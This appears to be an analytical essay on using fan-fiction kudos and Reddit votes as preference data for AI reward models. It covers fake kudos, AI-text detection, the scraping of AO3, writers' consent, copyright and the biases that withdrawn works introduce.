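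An AO3 volunteer told users that the site couldn't distinguish real kudos from fake ones. The most effective defence was to restrict a work to registered users, which kept the bot out but also turned away readers without accounts.

Fake kudos distort the kudos-to-hits ratio even more than the raw count. A work with 30 kudos and 600 hits has a ratio of 5%, slightly below the median that Jacobsen and colleagues found. If a bot adds 150 kudos and no hits, the ratio rises to 30%, more than three times the cutoff for their top quarter. Keeping only pairs in which one story leads on both kudos and ratio doesn't protect against this, because the bot raises both.

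Researchers could discard works with implausible ratios, but that would miss a work that received only 20 fake kudos. A better option is to count only kudos from registered users, whose names appear under each work. AO3 accounts require an invitation, so creating hundreds of fake ones takes more effort than leaving guest kudos. However, this count excludes readers without accounts.

Outages can also leave readers' approval unrecorded. AO3 was offline from 29 October to 15 November 2026 after a security incident (Minkel, 2026, *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*), and readers passed around copies of stories on shared drives and mirror sites. Reading a copy adds no hits or kudos to the original. A work posted on 28 October lost most of the period when new works get the most attention, so researchers who match works by month should leave out those posted shortly before the shutdown.

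Fake votes are harder to spot on Reddit because a downloaded score doesn't show who voted or when, and nobody outside the company can tell how many story votes are genuine. Glenski and Weninger's experiment showed that automated voting is possible, and a few fake votes could change the label of a pair of stories with close scores.

### Dates, detectors and author histories

The simplest way to avoid AI stories is to use only stories posted before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. All of StoryER's stories and nearly all of LitBench's training stories were posted before then. LitBench's test set begins on 2 January 2023, so it could include AI stories, and the filters that Fein and colleagues describe don't include a check for AI text.

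AI-written stories probably have a modest effect on the results. If 10% of the test pairs contained an AI story and the best model could only guess on those, its accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 81% instead of the reported 78%. Someone could check this by running a detector on the test stories and reporting accuracy separately for pairs with a flagged story. A test set of older stories would avoid the problem, but the models are more likely to have seen those stories in training.

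A cut-off date also leaves out later changes in readers' tastes. AO3 had about 300 *Heated Rivalry* works in November 2025 and more than 40,000 by the following summer, and a dataset that ends in 2022 would contain none of them. Stories written before the cut-off may still have votes cast after it. Fansplaining reports that some readers now look for fan fiction from before chatbots, so old works may be gaining kudos partly because they are old. To exclude that effect, a researcher needs vote counts saved before late 2022 as well as stories written before then.

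Detectors would let a dataset include newer stories, but when AI stories are rare, more of the flagged stories are false positives. Suppose a detector catches every AI story and wrongly flags 4% of human ones. If 10% of 1,000 stories are AI-written, it flags 100 AI stories and 36 human ones, so about a quarter of the flagged stories are human. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 20 AI stories and 39 human ones, so about two thirds are human.

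Those mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor and co-founder of the organisation behind AO3, told Columbia News Service that detectors may misidentify translated works and the writing of people whose first language isn't English. If so, discarding every flagged story would remove some kinds of human writing from the data. Before using a detector, a researcher should run it on several thousand stories from the same community posted before 2022. Nearly every flag would be a mistake, so the results would show how often the detector wrongly flags stories and which kinds it flags.

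A third check is to use the author's history, keeping recent stories only from people who were already posting before chatbots existed and perhaps dropping anyone whose output suddenly multiplied. This requires author names, which CreativePreferences doesn't record, and it can miss established writers who start using AI. A sudden increase in output may have nothing to do with AI, because some authors save up stories or move old ones from another site. Keeping only established authors would also make reputation a bigger confound, since they are the most likely to have followers who vote for them.

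For training, the date cut-off is the safest of the three methods, because there are already more old stories than most projects need. Detectors and author histories are more useful for building a small recent test set, where a person can check each doubtful story.

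## Scraping of fan fiction for AI training and writers' resistance

Stories from before ChatGPT are free of chatbot prose, but their writers posted them before most people knew that companies might train language models on them. Many fan-fiction writers object to that use, and some have locked or deleted their work. Anyone building a dataset of kudos therefore has to decide whose work it's fair to collect, and has fewer works to choose from.

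### What the archive told writers in 2023

By 2023 fans had good reason to think that language models had been trained on their stories. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes a writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that could reproduce details of the "Omegaverse", a trope of erotic fan fiction with its own vocabulary. Those words rarely appear outside fan communities, so the model's training data almost certainly included text from them, though some of that text could have come from wikis or discussion threads rather than stories.

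In May 2023 the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs AO3, confirmed that text from the archive was in Common Crawl, a free public copy of much of the web that many AI developers train on. AO3 had added code in December 2022 asking Common Crawl not to copy the site again, but the OTW said it couldn't remove anything from existing datasets.

AO3 also limits how quickly visitors can open pages, with no exceptions for researchers. But it has no policy against "responsible data collection", which the OTW says includes academic research, search engines and backups on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The OTW argued that it would be difficult or impossible to block all scraping without blocking those uses too.

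The OTW's legal committee told the US Copyright Office that writers should be able to opt out of training sets. Some fans who commented on the statement wanted developers to ask writers first. One pointed out that an opt-out puts the burden on writers, and that people who have died or never hear about the scraping can't use it.

Several commenters also criticised the committee's chair, the law professor Betsy Rosenblatt, who had spoken enthusiastically about AI and fan fiction in an interview. Others defended her, saying a lawyer can think training is legal without approving of it. According to Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?*, writers were threatening to pull their stories, mainly because AO3 wouldn't ban AI-written works.

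### The 2025 copy on Hugging Face

A much larger dispute began in April 2025. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* reports that a user called nyuuzyou had posted copies of seven sites, including AO3, on Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. The art and writing site PaperDemon broke the news on 15 April.

The AO3 copy contained the full text of about 12.6 million works, according to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*. To make it, nyuuzyou went through every work ID from 1 to 63,200,000 and kept the publicly available works. The archive had about 15 million works later that year, so the copy held roughly five sixths of it. The rest were locked or newer than the copy.

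The dataset card lists each work's author, tags, rating, length and date, but not its kudos, hits or comments. A developer could use the dataset to train a language model to imitate fan fiction, but would have to look up the kudos separately to build preference pairs.

Complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) followed. This US law protects websites from liability for their users' uploads if they remove infringing material when notified. By 23 April, all of nyuuzyou's datasets on Hugging Face were disabled or gone. nyuuzyou then uploaded them to ModelScope, a Chinese site, and to a personal website based in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared within hours, but Fanlore lists the copy on the personal site as still live.

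nyuuzyou also contested the takedown and had heard nothing a week later. As MTLR's *DMCA vs. Fair Use*, a law review article, explains, people who think a site wrongly removed their material can send a counter-notice, and many base it on fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying. The site then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court. Hugging Face evidently hadn't restored this dataset, because its page still showed the takedown notice in November 2025. The page also recorded 2,244 downloads in one month, so other copies probably survive on private computers.

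By April 2026 Hugging Face hosted a different kind of AO3 dataset, with metadata and identifiers for about 13 million works but none of the stories. In the description of *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, yrtsk lists training generative AI among the dataset's purposes. Even without the stories, the dataset gives scrapers the addresses of the works.

### What the archive can and can't stop

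AO3's request to Common Crawl works only with crawlers whose operators choose to obey it. Rate limits apply to everyone, but a scraper with enough computers can get around them. If the archive let each internet address open one page every five seconds, one computer would need ten years to try 63.2 million IDs, while 200 computers with separate addresses would finish in under three weeks.

In its 2023 statement, AO3 suggested that worried writers restrict their works to registered users. Fanlore's *Restricted Work* notes that such works don't appear in searches by people who aren't logged in. The restriction keeps out ordinary crawlers, but anyone with an account can still open the work and save a copy.

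The outage of autumn 2026 showed how those copies can spread. *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (Cole, 2026) describes ao3.life, a site that offered copied works as e-books and sold AI-narrated audiobooks of them. Its creator said that AI agents running on 40 virtual machines had searched the internet for shared drives and earlier scrapes. One author found all of their stories on the site, although every story had been locked on AO3.

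The site had 126,592 visitors in its first 24 hours and received more than 2,000 takedown requests before its creator closed it. Writers were supposed to prove authorship by leaving a note on their AO3 profiles, which they couldn't do while AO3 was down.

AO3's terms of service also give writers little protection. The archive permits responsible data collection, and a rule against other kinds would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader abroad. On 4 December 2026, OTW's *Organization for Transformative Works Status* (2026) still listed downloads as available only in HTML, the format of web pages, one of the temporary restrictions remaining from the outage. This inconveniences people with e-readers but makes little difference to scrapers, which collect web pages anyway.

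### Locking, deleting and misleading text

After the 2025 upload, many writers locked their works and urged others to do the same. A petition, *Make AO3 Hire Coders to Prevent AI Scraping of Stories*, asked the archive for stronger defences. Minkel reports that during the 2026 outage, some writers said they would delete everything once the site came back. They were angry at readers who shared copies of their stories without asking and at the people running mirror sites.

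Nobody seems to have published a count of the works that writers have locked or deleted because of AI. A researcher could estimate how many works have left public view since the 2025 copy was made by picking 10,000 of its IDs at random and checking how many still open without an account. At one page every five seconds, this would take about 14 hours, and the margin of error would be at most one percentage point. The estimate would also include stories that writers withdrew for other reasons, such as to publish them or because they no longer liked them.

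Writers could also post misleading text to spoil the data, but this is unlikely to do much damage to a large dataset. Even 10,000 nonsense stories would make up less than 0.1% of a scrape of 12.6 million works. In preference data, these stories might even help the developer, because readers would leave them few kudos and a reward model would learn to give nonsense a low score. Misleading text could have more effect on what a model learns about an obscure character or fandom, because there is little other text about it.

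### Who owns a fan story

A fan writer normally holds the copyright in what they add, such as the wording, new scenes and original characters, but not in the characters and settings they borrow from someone else. US copyright law doesn't protect any part of a work that uses borrowed material unlawfully, so a fan writer who sued an AI company might first have to show that the story was itself fair use. The company would probably claim fair use for its training. The writer's fair use claim could be stronger, because courts consider whether a use is commercial and fan fiction is usually free.

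US rulings on AI training remain divided. The Library Copyright Alliance, quoted in *Research Library Collections and AI*, holds that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Even if the courts reject that view, few fan writers are in a good position to sue. Writers have to register the copyright in a US work before they can sue over it, and most people who post stories for free have probably never done so.

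Takedown notices are cheaper, but they have to come from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. One defender of the 2025 dataset argued that the OTW couldn't send valid notices because it doesn't own the stories. The objection is reasonable unless writers had authorised the OTW to act for them, but the same person conceded that writers could send their own. Removing a single story would also have been awkward, because each file covered 100,000 consecutive IDs and held about 20,000 stories on average, and the host would have had to rebuild the whole file.

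Canada's copyright exception, fair dealing, covers only the purposes listed in its copyright law, so a developer there would have to argue that training counts as research or another listed purpose. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows data mining of text that people can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has opted out. Research organisations can mine the text for scientific research despite an opt-out. A fan writer's opt-out could therefore restrict a company in Europe but not a university doing scientific research.

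### How Reddit stories differ

Writers on r/WritingPrompts also keep the copyright in their stories, but Reddit's user agreement gives the company a broad licence that it can pass on to others. A developer can therefore seek permission from one company instead of thousands of writers. Fein and colleagues asked Reddit about its terms while preparing LitBench but received no reply.

LitBench's test set lists comment IDs instead of texts, so writers can keep a story out of later downloads by deleting it. Anyone who downloaded the story before it was deleted still has it, and writers may never learn that their stories are in the benchmark. Deleting a story from AO3 doesn't remove it from nyuuzyou's copy or from any other copy that people have already saved.

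### Public text and consent

Researchers have a good case for studying public stories without asking every author. In *Beyond Style*, Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan argue that individual consent is impossible for studies of very large collections and may not be meaningful, because the results describe general patterns rather than particular people. They still want researchers to consider possible harm before starting. Many fan writers are young or belong to marginalised groups, and wider attention to their stories could reveal their sexuality or gender identity to family or employers. The 2025 copy included usernames, which increases that risk.

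One Hugging Face user who supports open datasets complained that the protests hurt small developers while large companies train on similar data without disclosing it. Common Crawl defends its own collection as a way to keep information from staying under corporate control. Open data does let outsiders check what a model was trained on. But secrecy at large companies is a reason to demand disclosure from them, and it doesn't show that fan writers have consented to the use of their work.

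Many fan fiction writers share their stories as gifts to other fans, and don't consider that permission to train a model on them. One AO3 user wrote on Hugging Face that scrapers see only an end product to collect, and ignore the choices and effort behind it. *FicSim* (Johnson, Bertsch et al., 2025) cites a 2023 Authors Guild survey in which 96% of the professional authors who responded also opposed the use of their work for AI training without their explicit consent.

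Writers may reasonably object more to a reward model, which helps a machine write stories that compete with theirs for readers, than to a study of style, from which people learn about fan fiction. Using votes as training data is a further problem because readers leave kudos to thank an author, not to label data.

*FicSim* shows that asking permission can work on a small scale. Johnson and colleagues wanted long fan-fiction stories to test how well language models recognise similarities in plot, tone and theme. They wrote to each author through AO3 to explain the project and included only stories whose authors signed a consent form. Authors can withdraw at any time, and users of the dataset must agree not to train models on it.

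Johnson and colleagues also chose stories begun after AO3 blocked Common Crawl in December 2022, so that language models were less likely to have been trained on them. The 2025 copy weakens that safeguard because it includes public works posted long after the block.

A reward model needs far more stories than a test set does, and asking tens of thousands of authors for permission would be slow. Asking could also skew the data, because authors who agree may write differently from those who refuse, and the most popular authors may be too busy to answer.

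Permission from authors doesn't cover the readers who left kudos. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a collection of 45.9 million kudos from 1.3 million registered users on 306,111 AO3 works. The dataset uses numbers in place of usernames and leaves out the stories. But AO3 displays the names of registered users who left kudos under each work, so if the data shows which works received the kudos, someone could compare the two and identify many of the readers.

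### How withdrawn works bias kudos data

Locking a work limits both who can read it and who can leave kudos. The works in that collection averaged 266 kudos, of which 150 came from registered users the researchers could identify. Up to 44% of the kudos may therefore have come from guests, who couldn't have read the works if they had been locked.

Locking a story to registered users can make it look less popular by raw kudos but better liked by the ratio of kudos to hits. Suppose a hypothetical story has 1,000 readers who each visit once. The 600 guests leave 30 kudos and the 400 registered users leave 60, so the ratio is 9%. If the author had locked the story from the start and no guest had created an account, it would have 60 kudos from 400 hits, or 15%. A story locked partway through would fall somewhere in between, and the final counts don't show when the author locked it.

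Withdrawals also remove some of the most popular works. Fansplaining's *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction* cites *Manacled*, a *Harry Potter* story that was the second-most-read work on AO3 in late 2024. Its author, SenLinYu, had announced that it would be removed ahead of a published version in 2025. People were selling bound copies for profit despite efforts to stop them.

If popular works in one style disappear more often than unpopular ones, a reward model can learn a preference that readers don't have. Suppose 1,000 pairs compare a story in style A with one in style B, and each style wins 500. Authors then withdraw 30% of the winning A stories and 10% of the losing ones, while every B story stays up. Style A now has 350 wins and 450 losses, so it wins about 44% of the remaining pairs. A Bradley–Terry model would score style A lower than style B by $\ln(450/350) \approx 0.25$, although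 readers liked the two styles equally.

If authors had withdrawn winning and losing A stories at the same rate, there would be fewer pairs but no such bias. Researchers therefore need to know both how many works are missing and how withdrawals relate to kudos. A file AO3 released in March 2021 could help with part of this. It lists the date, language and length of AO3's works and whether each was restricted, which gives a baseline from before the disputes over AI, but AO3 described it as a one-time release.

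To measure later changes, a researcher could save the public kudos and hits for a sample of works, then check every few months which works were still public. If popular works disappeared more often, the researcher could give more weight to the popular works that remained. Suppose 70% of popular works in a fandom and 90% of unpopular ones were still public. Each remaining popular work would count as $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ works and each unpopular one as $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. In the example with styles A and B, these weights would restore the equal result. They can't correct for other differences between the works that authors withdraw and those they leave up, for example if authors lock their more personal stories first.

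Logging in to collect locked works would fill some of the gaps, but it would ignore the clearest sign authors can give that they don't want strangers copying their stories. The 2025 copy wouldn't solve the problem either, because it has the text of many works that are no longer public but not their kudos, and deleted works no longer have pages where those could be looked up.
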